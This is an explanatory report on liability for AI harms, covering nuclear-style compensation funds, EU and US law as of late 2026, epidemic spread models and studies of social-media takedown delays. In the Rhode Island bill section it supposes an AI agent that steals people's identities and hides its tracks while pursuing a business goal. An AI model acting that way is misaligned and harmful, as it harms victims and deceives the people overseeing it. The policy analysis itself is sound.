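Nuclear power posed a similar problem in the 1950s, when American companies were reluctant to build reactors because a bad accident could cost more than they owned. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators were strictly liable and had to buy about $50 million to $65 million of private insurance, and the federal government guaranteed a further layer of coverage. Congress later replaced most of the federal layer with payments that every reactor operator owes after an accident at any reactor. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded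 Law* (Tran, 2026) examines whether this approach could work for AI harms that cross borders.

Many European countries follow the Paris Convention, which has three layers of compensation for nuclear accidents. Private insurance provides at least €700 million, the reactor's country at least €500 million, and the member states together at least €300 million. Victims claim only from the reactor's operator and don't have to prove fault. The rules for oil spills from tankers are similar. The shipowner is strictly liable up to a limit based on the ship's size. A fund financed by companies that receive oil by sea pays for damage above that limit, up to a second limit.

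No-fault compensation funds are good at getting money to victims. Nobody has to work out which of several companies was careless, and victims can claim even if the company responsible has gone bankrupt. During the Covid-19 pandemic, an international scheme paid people injured by new vaccines without requiring proof of fault, including in countries whose courts could not have handled the claims. A similar fund could help victims of AI harms that nobody can trace to a particular developer.

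They do less to prevent very large harms. The three layers of the Paris Convention add up to €1.5 billion, or less than 2% of a $100 billion harm. Capping liability can also weaken deterrence. If the law limited a developer's liability to $5 billion, a company with $100 billion in assets would have no more financial reason to take care than one with $5 billion. (A cap above everything the developer owns would make no difference.)

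Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because he thinks nobody could write rules that would make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. Regulators know how to make reactors safe, he argues, so safety rules can prevent accidents while the capped liability scheme compensates victims. For AI, he wants developers and their insurers to bear the cost of the worst outcomes.

Deciding who should pay is also harder for AI harms than for nuclear accidents, which happen at a plant with one operator. An AI harm might begin with a model from an American developer that a start-up in South-East Asia adapted for patients in a third country. Tran notes that the start-up may be unable to bear the cost, and that nobody has settled how much responsibility the original developer should take. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, and countries with little AI industry might object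 to paying for other countries' mistakes. If taxpayers backed the fund, they would take on losses while private companies kept the profits.

Tran doesn't propose a specific design, and expects rivalry between the major powers to make agreement difficult. Even the nuclear treaties took decades to link. Europe's Paris Convention and the United Nations' Vienna Convention operated separately until the late 1980s, so an accident in a country party to one didn't automatically create liability for damage in a country party to the other.

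### Whether liability or regulation should come first

Weil wants liability at the centre of AI policy, with regulation to fill the gaps, while van der Merwe and colleagues want the reverse. They agree that courts can adapt to new technology case by case, that an industry may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency, and that developers understand their systems better than officials do.

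Weil's best argument is that liability doesn't require people to agree in advance about how dangerous AI is. A regulator has to decide how strict to be while experts disagree, and may set rules that are much too strict or too weak. Under liability, a company whose systems turn out to be harmless pays nothing. Weil also responds to the complaint that courts develop the law too slowly, noting that legislatures can set clear liability rules before the first case reaches a judge.

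But even a clear rule's effect depends on how dangerous the company thinks its system is. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this problem to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated the prize's value. The developers most eager to release powerful models may be those that have most underestimated the risk, and the threat of damages will restrain them least. A safety rule binds them whatever they believe. Weil proposes compulsory insurance to address this, which is a good solution if the insurer judges the risk better than the developer does.

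Weil accepts that lawsuits cannot address some harms. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and competitive pressure leads OpenAI to release its next system with less care. If that system caused an accident, no court would hold Meta liable. Weil therefore thinks governments may need to regulate open release directly. They may also need to help protect models from theft by foreign states and to deal with harms such as election interference, for which courts rarely award damages.

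Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, is more wary of broad tort liability. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers that volunteer. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. This would give them more certainty than waiting for courts in fifty states to decide what reasonable care means.

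Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such a shield gives companies less reason to do more than the standard requires, and could freeze safety practices while the field is still young. For the largest harms, the shield would weaken liability less than it seems to, because developers could not have paid for most of the damage anyway. Safety would then depend almost entirely on the quality of the certifiers' standards and on whether the riskiest developers volunteered for certification.

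### The law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, the *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), extends strict liability for defects to software, including AI systems. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary. Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A manufacturer can also be liable for missing security updates while it still controls the software, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Member states must write the directive into national law. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill to parliament.

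The directive helps individuals who suffer injury or property damage. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so people whose AI agent loses their money would need another basis for a claim, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Businesses can't claim under it, which excludes much of the damage from a large cyberattack. It also doesn't require developers to buy insurance, so a large judgment could go unpaid.

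In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament was divided in October 2026 over whether to bring it back. Socialist and Green members want a new law, and one wants it to cover AI testing and development as well as finished products. A leading centre-right member said the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook.

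The United States still relies mainly on state tort law. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*). In the House, Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would help injured third parties bring claims against companies that build AI systems (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes her text as a draft. Both measures were still proposals in October 2026.

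A 2025 Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design addresses cases where no person did anything clearly wrong. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and covers its tracks. Under current law, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken. The bill would instead make the developer liable if a human would be liable for doing the same thing, provided that neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended or could have foreseen the agent's conduct.

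Courts could also extend strict liability without a new law. Porcaro argues that advanced AI is ultrahazardous, like blasting with dynamite, because some danger remains however careful the developer is. But courts have traditionally applied this rule to physical harm, and many AI harms involve stolen data or money. Kahn reports growing support for strict liability but warns that it could discourage open-source development and push AI companies to compete with their own customers.

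Apart from lawsuits over sexual images made with the chatbot Grok, the best-known American AI liability cases concern harm to individual users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed, although most courts have declined to treat software as a product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the claims never went to trial.

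Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after several families had sued it, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs and possible liability from lawsuits. An American bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against the company, and people with unpaid claims for damages share what remains after secured lenders take their part. An AI developer can therefore run out of money while it faces only claims for individual injuries, which are far smaller than the claims a catastrophe would produce.

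## Models of spread and how fast a response must be

When the threat of damages fails to prevent a harm, someone has to stop it while it is still spreading. Their chances of success depend on how quickly the harm grows and how long they take to respond. Epidemiologists have studied this problem for decades, and researchers have since applied similar mathematics to the spread of social media posts.

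### Doubling times

Suppose the number of cases doubles every 6 hours, where a case could be an infected person, a hacked computer or a copy of a post. Responders who take 24 hours face 16 times as many cases as there were at the start, because four doublings have passed. If they take 48 hours, they face 256 times as many. With a response time *T* and a doubling time *d*, the number of cases grows by a factor of:

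2^(*T*/*d*)

Doubling the response time squares this factor. Responding 6 hours sooner halves the number of cases, whether the time is saved in detection, decision or action.

Responders rarely know the doubling time at first. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* (Biggerstaff, Cowling and colleagues, 2020) collected estimates of it from the first 60 days of the COVID-19 epidemic, and these ranged from 2.3 to 7.4 days. A week's delay would have multiplied cases by about eight at the shortest estimate and not quite doubled them at the longest.

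A harm that spreads by doubling slows down as targets become scarce. If a single case doubled every 6 hours, it would become more than a billion within eight days, so most harms growing at that rate would run out of targets before then. Responders who arrive after growth slows have little left to protect, and a preliminary injunction would usually come far too late to help.

### How many new cases each case causes

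The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of new cases that one case directly causes. The harm grows if *R* is above 1 and dies out if *R* is below 1. The generation time is the average time between a case and the new cases it causes.

Together, these two numbers determine how fast a harm grows. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, give an approximate formula for the doubling time:

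0.69 × generation time / (*R* − 1)

A harm with an *R* of 3 and a generation time of 17 hours doubles about every 6 hours, as does one with an *R* of 1.5 and a generation time of 4.3 hours. Responders have to prevent two-thirds of new cases to stop the first harm and only a third to stop the second, but each case of the second starts causing others much sooner.

Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, call *R* the strength of an epidemic and its growth rate the speed. They show that either can measure how hard an epidemic is to stop. If responders are equally likely to find a case in any hour of its life, they stop the spread when the rate at which they find each case exceeds the growth rate. For a harm that doubles every 6 hours, they would have to reach cases within about 8.7 hours on average, or 1.44 times the doubling time. Responders can use this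 rule without knowing *R*, but it is too optimistic if some cases can't be found or if nobody can spot a case in its first few hours.

### The condition for catching up

Suppose that responders catch a share *e* of all cases, and that each of these has already done a share *f* of its onward spread. A case they miss causes *R* new cases on average, and a case they catch causes *R* × *f*. The average over all cases is therefore:

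*R* × [(1 − *e*) + *e* × *f*]

The response catches up if this is below 1. With an *R* of 3 and perfect detection, responders must catch each case before it has done a third of its spreading. If they detect only 80% of cases, the limit falls to a sixth, because the missed cases alone produce 0.6 new cases for every case, averaged over all cases. The table gives the limit on *f* for other values.

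| *R* | All cases caught | 80% caught | 60% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 58% | 44% |
| 2 | 50% | 38% | 17% |
| 3 | 33% | 17% | Impossible |
| 5 | 20% | Impossible | Impossible |

For table entries marked "impossible", even an instant response to every detected case would fail. Responders must catch more than 1 − 1/*R* of cases, however fast they act. For a harmful file with an *R* of 3, that is more than two-thirds of the copies, so a platform that finds only half cannot stop the spread.

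The time a given *f* allows depends on when the spreading happens. If a case spreads steadily for 24 hours and then stops, a third of its spread takes 8 hours and a sixth takes 4. If most of the spread comes early, as it does with posts, responders have less time.

A lower *R* makes containment easier. Cutting it from 3 to 1.5 doubles the share of spread that responders can miss and still contain it, assuming perfect detection, and makes 60% detection good enough. A developer can lower *R* with a control before release, such as a limit on how many messages an AI agent can send in an hour. This would give people more time to notice an agent spreading malicious software.

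Harm continues for a while after a response catches up with the spread. If the response brings *R* down to 0.8, 256 new cases lead to another 1,024 before the spread dies out. If the response had begun when there were only 16 new cases, another 64 would have followed. Responders who start late face more cases even if their methods are just as good.

Averages can also hide the fact that a few cases cause most of the spread. Biggerstaff and colleagues cite a study of the Chinese city of Shenzhen in which 8.9% of COVID-19 cases caused 80% of infections. If responders could identify such cases immediately, they would prevent 80% of the spread by catching fewer than one case in ten. So *e* should measure the share of the spread that the caught cases would have caused, which can differ greatly from their share of all cases.

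### Diseases that spread before anyone notices

The catch-up condition comes from Fraser and colleagues, who used it to compare diseases. Health workers usually isolate people once they have symptoms, so *f* is the share of transmission from people who don't yet have symptoms or never develop them. If isolation is immediate and perfect, *f* must be below 1/*R* for the response to catch up.

| Disease | *R* without controls | Share of spread before symptoms | Limit under perfect isolation | What the model predicts |
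|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | Below 11% | 25% to 50% | Effective isolation is enough |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0% to 20% | 10% to 25% | Isolation works if health workers also trace contacts |
| Pandemic influenza | Up to 21 | 30% to 50% | 5% or more | Very hard to control |
| HIV | Up to about 5 | Above 80% | 20% or more | Isolation and tracing would have done little early on |

SARS, a respiratory disease that killed at least 800 people in 2003, was the easiest of the four to control. Patients seem to have been most infectious 5 to 10 days after they fell ill, so hospitals had time to isolate them. One study put *R* as high as 7, but even then the limit would have been 14%, above the estimated share of spread that happened before symptoms. Each HIV case infects fewer people than a smallpox case, but HIV is harder to stop because most of those people catch it before the first person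 has symptoms.

Isolation is never immediate, and any delay raises *f*. In Hong Kong, SARS patients waited at least two days on average before entering hospital, although the wait shortened during the outbreak. The table therefore shows the best that isolation could achieve.

Responders have time to contain some diseases because newly infected people cannot yet infect others. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* (Klinkenberg, Fraser and Heesterbeek, 2006) models contact tracing, in which health workers find the people a patient may have infected and quarantine them. In the model, tracing could still work after some delay for smallpox and SARS. For influenza, it barely worked even with no delay, and a half-day delay made it useless. A small delay can make a large difference if it means people are quarantined just after they become infectious instead of just before.

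Social media posts leave no such time to respond. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) found in *The Half-Life of a Tweet* that a tweet's views peak, on average, 72 seconds after posting.

Spread early in each infection does not always make an outbreak much harder to control, however. Fraser and colleagues compared diseases with known values of *R*, but in a new outbreak people often know only how fast cases are growing. Dushoff and Park point out that if more of the spread happens early, each case needs to cause fewer others to produce the same growth, so *R* must be lower. Responders then have less time to act on each case but can miss more of the spread and still stop the outbreak. In Dushoff and Park's model of an HIV programme that tests people and treats them immediately, these two effects nearly cancel out.

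### Delays in tracing COVID-19 cases

*A renewal equation model to assess roles and limitations of contact tracing* (Scarabel, Pellis and colleagues, 2021) estimates how delay in the COVID-19 response raised *f*, the share of transmission that occurs before isolation. About 45% of transmission came before symptoms, and a two-day delay in diagnosis raised *f* to about 75%. With an *R* of 2.5, isolation alone could stop the spread only if *f* was below 40%. Even immediate diagnosis would therefore not have been enough without contact tracing or measures to reduce *R*, such as physical distancing. Other estimates of early transmission are higher. *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* attributes 62% of transmission to something other than direct contact with a person who had symptoms.

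In *Impact of delays on effectiveness of contact tracing strategies for COVID-19*, Kretzschmar, Rozhnova and colleagues (2020) simulated a population in which physical distancing had already reduced *R* from 2.5 to 1.2. Adding immediate testing and perfect tracing reduced *R* to 0.8. But if people waited three days or more between first symptoms and a positive test, even perfect tracing could not bring *R* below 1. The table shows how much of a detected patient's onward spread the programme could prevent if tracers reached contacts as soon as the test came back.

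| Days from symptoms to positive test | Onward spread prevented, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 79.9% |
| 3 | 41.8% |
| 7 | 4.9% |

Speed could also make up for poor coverage. In the same model, a phone app that only 20% of people used reduced *R* by 17.6%, while conventional tracing reduced it by 2.5%. The comparison depends on the generous assumption that the app eliminated a four-day wait for a test and a three-day wait to reach contacts.

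A response can also become slower as cases rise. Scarabel and colleagues simulated an epidemic that a contact-tracing programme with limited capacity had under control. When tracing stopped for 30 days and then resumed, it brought the epidemic back under control. After a 50-day break, there were too many cases for the tracers to handle, and the epidemic kept growing even after tracing resumed. Any response that relies on people, including content moderation, could fail in the same way.

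Real delays have sometimes done less damage than models would suggest. In the autumn of 2020, a data error in England kept 15,861 positive test results from reaching the contact tracers. The patients got their results as usual, but tracing took about six days from the test instead of three. Fetzer and Graeber (2021) treated the error as a natural experiment in *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing*, and a preliminary version of their study estimated that it led to more than 125,000 additional infections and 1,500 deaths.

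Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, instead followed the affected patients' contacts and the people those contacts met. In this second group, 7.9% of those outside the household became infected, compared with 5.9% where tracing had not been delayed. But most of the contacts lived in the same household, where the delay made no measurable difference, and neither hospital admissions nor deaths clearly increased.

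The two studies measured different things. Fetzer and Graeber's regional comparison could include infections that nobody reported to the tracers, but growth that was already under way could also have been mistaken for an effect of the error. Findlater and colleagues could miss infections among people the patients never named. They suggest the delay had little effect partly because ordinary tracing was already slow and partly because people were seeing few others. A three-day delay matters most when the normal response is fast enough to prevent most of the spread.

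The evidence for contact tracing is much stronger in models than in observational studies. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, a systematic review, found that models consistently predicted that prompt, thorough tracing could stop the disease and that slower tracing could only reduce its spread. The 14 observational studies it covered also linked tracing to better control, but the reviewers rated that evidence as very low certainty.

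### Removing harmful posts

Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, apply similar reasoning to social media, asking how much harm a platform avoids by removing a post after a given time. They model posting as a self-exciting process, in which each post makes further posts more likely for a while. Some new posts appear at a background rate, as people post of their own accord, and others are responses to earlier posts.

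A post's influence is strongest at the start and then fades according to a power law. The rate at which it draws reactions is proportional to:

(*t* + *c*)^−(1 + *a*)

Here *t* is the time since the post appeared, *c* is a short delay before users react, and *a* determines how quickly they forget the post. A power law falls steeply at first but flattens later, so an old post can keep drawing a few reactions for a long time.

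Schneider and Rizoiu define a harmful post's potential harm, *n\**, as the expected number of other harmful posts it directly causes. This is the equivalent of *R*, and in their model it is always below 1, so every chain of posts eventually dies out. Moderators therefore only affect how large each chain becomes before it ends, and don't have to catch up with a growing epidemic.

One post leads to *n\** others, which lead to *n\**² more, and so on. Including the original, the expected total is 1/(1 − *n\**). If the platform removes every harmful post at age Δ, each one directly causes only *n\**Δ others, the number it causes before removal. The total falls to 1/(1 − *n\**Δ), and the share of harm avoided is:

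(*n\** − *n\**Δ) / (1 − *n\**Δ)

The researchers fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022. One set contained 479,051 posts with the hashtag #climatescam, which people used to dispute climate science. In a typical period, *n\** was 0.75 and the content half-life was 7.48 minutes, meaning that a post drew half of all its direct reactions within that time. The researchers set *c* at 30 seconds.

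These numbers are enough to work out what happens if the platform removes posts after 24 hours. In this model the half-life equals *c* × (2^(1/*a*) − 1), which makes *a* about 0.25. The share of direct reactions still to come after a time Δ is [*c*/(*c* + Δ)]^*a*. For 24 hours, or 86,400 seconds, that is:

(30 / 86,430)^0.25 ≈ 13.6%

The other 86.4% of reactions come before removal, so *n\**Δ is 0.75 × 0.864, or about 0.648. The harm avoided is therefore:

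(0.75 − 0.648) / (1 − 0.648) ≈ 29%

Without removal, one post leads to a total of four posts, including itself. Removal reduces the total to 2.84. No response can undo the original post, so only the other three are preventable, and removal prevents about 39% of them.

Late removal can be more useful against content that spreads more easily. Schneider and Rizoiu also studied posts with the hashtags #americafirst and #americansfirst, where *n\** was 0.44 and the half-life 13.97 minutes. A larger share of direct reactions came after 24 hours, about 19%, but removal at that point would have avoided only 13% of the harm, because each prevented reaction would have led to fewer others. To avoid 20% of the harm, the platform would have had to remove these posts within 2.2 hours, compared with about a week for #climatescam under the same formula.

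The researchers therefore suggest that moderators concentrate on posts with an *n\** above 0.8, where removal can avoid more than half the harm. That is good advice only if moderators can estimate *n\** before most of the reactions have arrived.

### How much depends on the long tail

Removing a post after 24 hours still prevents some harm, even though half of the reactions come in under eight minutes, because reactions decay as a power law. If they decayed exponentially, the remaining reactions would halve every 7.48 minutes. After 24 hours, or 192 half-lives, removal would prevent almost nothing. The table compares the harm avoided under the two assumptions, using the same *n\** and half-life.

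| Time of removal | Power law | Exponential decay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 58% | 54% |
| 1 hour | 48% | 1% |
| 6 hours | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 24 hours | 29% | Almost 0% |
| 7 days | 20% | Almost 0% |

A short half-life alone therefore doesn't make a slow response useless. The response's usefulness depends on how much spread is still to come after most of it has happened.

*Deciding what to display* (2014) provides some independent evidence for a power law. It found that sharing of news organisations' tweets followed one from the second minute. But the data covered only the hour after each tweet, while the benefit of removal after 24 hours depends on what happens much later.

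Pfeffer and colleagues followed tweets for longer and found that the median tweet took about 80 minutes to collect half of its first day's views. They concluded that about 95% of tweets drew no relevant number of views after the first day. Their figures still show a modest tail, since a third of tweets gained more than another 10% in views between the first and third days, while about 30% gained none. Because these figures measure views rather than reactions, they support a long tail but don't confirm its size.

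The #climatescam result depends on posts drawing reactions for much longer than three days. On the fitted curve, about 43% of the reactions after the first 24 hours come more than a month after the post. If posts drew no reactions after 30 days, removal at 24 hours would avoid about 17% of the harm instead of 29%. The original calculation also assumes that moderators catch every harmful post. If they missed half, the benefit would fall by about as much.

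Schneider and Rizoiu also didn't check which individual tweets were harmful. They assumed that harmful and harmless posts on a topic spread in the same way. Their 29% is best read as an estimate of what removal could achieve for posts that spread in a certain way.

They chose 24 hours because they believed it was the deadline under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. But Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, note that the act only requires timely action, and they measured typical delays of days to weeks. Even a strict deadline would usually start when someone reports a post, while the model counts from when it is posted, so a platform that acts within 24 hours of a report could still miss the model's deadline by several days.

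### Where the comparison with epidemics fails

A single post can reach a million people directly, whereas a virus needs a long chain of infections. If someone with ten million followers posts a fake image and nobody shares it, *R* is zero, yet millions of people may have seen it. In Schneider and Rizoiu's model, accounts with more followers prompt more reactions, but the model counts posts, not the people who see them. The catch-up condition doesn't help with a broadcast like this, where what matters is how many people see the post before it is removed. If the post collected views as quickly as the median tweet in Pfeffer and colleagues' study, removing it after 80 minutes would prevent only about half of its first-day views.

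Removing a post also differs from isolating a patient because people may have saved copies, which removal doesn't delete. Someone can upload the file again, perhaps on a platform where moderators have never seen it. In Schneider and Rizoiu's model, removal doesn't change the background rate at which people start new chains. If 1,000 people independently post something like the #climatescam material, removal after 24 hours reduces the expected total from 4,000 posts to about 2,840. Instant removal would still leave the original 1,000, and the platform would have to keep removing new ones for as long as people kept posting them.

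Many epidemics slow because people who recover are immune, at least for a time, but seeing a harmful post gives no such protection. Truong and colleagues point out that the same user can see many illegal posts, or one post several times, and every new copy of a private image can hurt the person in it again. Online spread usually slows because people lose interest, but their interest can return. Pfeffer and colleagues note that some tweets go viral days or even months after posting. Computer worms are more like diseases, because installing a patch can make a machine immune to a particular worm.

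## How long social media takedowns take and what the delay costs

Under the Digital Services Act, large platforms in the European Union must report their moderation decisions to a public database. Each record gives the date a user posted the content and the date the platform acted on it. Truong and colleagues used these dates to measure takedown delays, then simulated how much less illegal posts would spread if platforms removed them faster.

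### Delays in the EU's records

The February 2026 version of their audit covers five platforms over the whole of 2024, and only content that the platforms themselves labelled illegal. LinkedIn and Pinterest had too few such records, and the researchers left out X because its data looked suspicious. For each platform they fitted an exponential curve, on which the share of content still online after a time *t* is:

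e^(−*t*/τ)

Here τ is the expected takedown delay. The last two columns of the table follow from the fitted curves.

| Platform | Records | Expected delay | Time until half is gone | Still online after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 4 days | Under 1% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 21 days | 38% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 60 days | 71% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 94 days | 80% |
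| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 198 days | 90% |

Very long delays were more common than the curves imply, so the researchers call these estimates optimistic.

The gap between YouTube and TikTok partly reflects what each platform removes. About 92% of YouTube's records concern copyright, where the expected delay is 276 days. Delays for hate speech are similar, at 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok, but for child endangerment they are 88 days on YouTube and one day on TikTok. TikTok took 6 days to remove intimate images posted without consent, 8 days for terrorist content and 54 for fraud.

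YouTube's longest delay, for privacy violations, was 2,362 days, or about six and a half years. The cause was probably a late complaint about an old video rather than slow handling. If someone complained in 2024 about a video posted in 2018 and YouTube removed it the next day, the recorded delay would still be six years.

The platforms write these records themselves. More than 99% of their decisions cite their own terms of service instead of the law, so the audit covers a small and possibly unusual part of what they remove. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the database with the platforms' separate transparency reports for the second half of 2025. In the database, Snapchat had recorded about 1.76 million actions in response to ordinary users' notices, but its report listed only 2,961. X reported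 388,095 such actions and entered none in the database. Although these mismatches concern counts rather than dates, they are a good reason to treat the audit's figures as rough. The database also omits illegal content that no platform ever removed.

### Simulating faster removal

To estimate how much harm the delays cause, Truong and colleagues used SimSoM, a program that simulates how posts spread among users who follow one another. Their network had 10,006 accounts and about 1.8 million follower links, based on real Twitter data. At each step, a simulated user writes a new post, reshares one from their feed or does nothing. Users are more likely to reshare appealing, recent and popular posts. Each illegal post has a fixed chance of removal at every step, set to match the expected delay, and removal deletes it from every feed at once.

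The researchers tried expected delays from two hours to 739 days, and compared 70 runs at each delay with 70 runs with no removals. They measured the share of illegal posts in users' feeds (prevalence), the number of times users saw such posts (impressions) and the number of different users who saw any (reach).

When the expected removal delay was under nine hours, impressions, reach and prevalence all fell by 95% to 100%. With a one-day delay, impressions and reach fell by only about 60%. Prevalence fell less as the delay grew, and beyond 46 days removal made almost no difference. TikTok and Facebook removed posts fast enough to have some effect on prevalence, but Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube did not. Delay weakens the effect on reach sooner than the effect on prevalence because a late removal can clear a post from people's feeds but can't undo their having seen it.

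The results hardly changed when the researchers varied the amount of illegal content, concentrated it among fewer users or replaced the Twitter network with an artificial one. Other assumptions could matter more. The model treats illegal posts as no more appealing than legal ones, so it would understate the harm from delay if illegal posts were more appealing. It also leaves out recommendations from accounts that a user doesn't follow, which are central to TikTok. And it assumes that people on sites as different as Snapchat and YouTube behave like Twitter users who share news links.

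The simulated posts may also spread too slowly at first. *If It Looks Like a User* (Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues, 2026) compared an extended version of SimSoM with real Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. The median wait for a post's first reshare was 4.9 hours in the simulation and about six minutes in the tweets. If the version in the audit is similarly slow, removing posts within a few hours or a day would achieve less than the audit suggests, and the nine-hour threshold is too long. The finding that removal after a month achieves little is safer, because faster spread would make late removal even less useful.

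### Facebook posts around the Capitol riot

In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of real removals using data on about two million Facebook posts by 2,551 American news publishers and influencers. The data covered 14 December 2020 to 15 January 2021, which included the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January.

The researchers checked daily which posts had disappeared. To estimate how much engagement (likes, other reactions, comments and shares) each would have received if it had stayed up, they looked at how surviving posts from the same page had performed. When they tested this method on 10,000 posts that were still online, its overall error was below 5%.

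Posts received 90% of their engagement within 30 hours. In the baseline period, before 4 January, posts that disappeared lasted a median of 21 hours, and their removal prevented 21.2% of the predicted engagement. Facebook tightened its rules after the riot and began to remove older posts on 12 January. Removals more than 30 hours after posting prevented 0.6% of predicted engagement.

Facebook removed about 575 posts a day from 12 to 15 January, compared with 183 in the baseline period, but the share of engagement prevented fell from 21% to 15%. Counting only removals would have made the clean-up look like a success.

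Viral posts made up only 61 of the 3,843 removed posts in the baseline period but received 45% of the engagement. Facebook took 31 hours on average to remove them, compared with 24 for all removed posts. In the hour before the median removal time, a viral post gained an average of 1,583 engagements, while an ordinary post gained 7.5.

The researchers could not see posts that Facebook blocked before publication, and they missed many that lasted less than a day, so their results mostly describe posts that got past Facebook's fastest moderation. For those posts, 21% is probably too high, because a post could stay up for as much as a day after the researchers last saw it. They also had to infer from the pattern of removals that Facebook, not the publishers, had deleted most of the posts.

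In *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) named this measure "prevented dissemination", the share of a post's predicted engagement that its removal prevents. They studied Facebook posts by news providers in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and estimated that removals prevented 24% to 30% of predicted engagement. According to Northeastern University's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research*, the data covered 2.6 million posts from the summer of 2023, which took a median of three hours to reach half of their engagement. Edelson blames Facebook's "fast feed algorithm and slow content moderation." Most of the removed posts were spam, so the result may not hold for illegal content.

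### Why estimates for a one-day delay differ

Estimates of what removal achieves after about a day range from 13% to 60%.

| Study | What it counts | Time of removal | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and Rizoiu | Harmful posts that a harmful post leads to | Exactly 24 hours | 13% or 29%, depending on the topic |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Engagement with the removed posts | Median of 21 hours | 21% |
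| Truong and colleagues | Views of illegal posts, and users who see any | 24 hours on average | About 60% |

The Facebook study counts only reactions to the removed post, while Schneider and Rizoiu's point-process model also counts later posts in the chain. The model's closest equivalent is the share of direct reactions still to come after 24 hours, which was about 14% for one topic and 19% for the other. By that measure, the model roughly agrees with the Facebook measurements, even though it describes Twitter.

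The 60% figure is the outlier, most likely because of how the simulation works. Removing a post in the simulation immediately removes every reshare, whereas in the point-process model each follow-on post stays up for its own 24 hours. Resharing also starts slowly in the simulation, which probably adds to the gap. The simulation's random removal times matter less. With an average delay of one day, 63% of its posts disappear within the first day, some of them very quickly, but the same random timing in the point-process model would raise its 29% only to about 33%.

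The measured figures of 20% to 30% therefore deserve more weight, at least for public posts by news pages. Even they could be too high, because they don't account for users replacing what a platform removes. When Verdolotti and colleagues simulated a ban on the five worst spreaders of low-quality posts, the remaining users reshared more such posts from other sources. This cancelled about a fifth of the reduction expected from the most effective way of choosing whom to ban.

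### Most of the delay comes before anyone reports the post

Platforms usually act quickly once they receive a report. Truong and colleagues note that most platforms reported a median time from notice to action of less than 24 hours for 2024. In 2022 reports under German and Austrian law, platforms said they removed 80% of illegal content within 24 hours. But half of the illegal content in Facebook's records stayed up for at least 21 days. Most of that time probably passed before anyone reported the content or Facebook's own systems found it.

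This evidence is indirect. The EU database doesn't record when a platform learned of a post, the reported medians cover more than illegal content, and a median can be low even when many cases are slow. Truong and colleagues want platforms to publish the date of detection or notice, which would show how long they take to act after learning of a post.

If most of the delay comes before anyone reports a post, deadlines that run from the report affect only a small part of it. Suppose nobody reports a post for 20 days. Cutting the platform's deadline from 24 hours to one hour would reduce the post's time online from 21 days to just over 20. Most people who would ever see the post would have seen it long before then. A short deadline helps much more if someone reports the post within minutes, as may happen when a violent attack is streamed live.

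### Legal deadlines

Lawmakers have nevertheless concentrated on the time after a report or an official order.

| Rule | Content | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's former Network Enforcement Act | Obviously illegal content | 24 hours | A complaint |
| Germany's former Network Enforcement Act | Other illegal content | 7 days | A complaint |
| EU Digital Services Act | Illegal content | "Expeditiously", with no fixed time | Knowledge of the content |
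| EU regulation on terrorist content online | Terrorist content | 1 hour | An authority's removal order |
| India's 2026 rules | Unlawful content | 3 hours | A government or court notice |
| India's 2026 rules | Intimate images posted without consent | 2 hours | A complaint |

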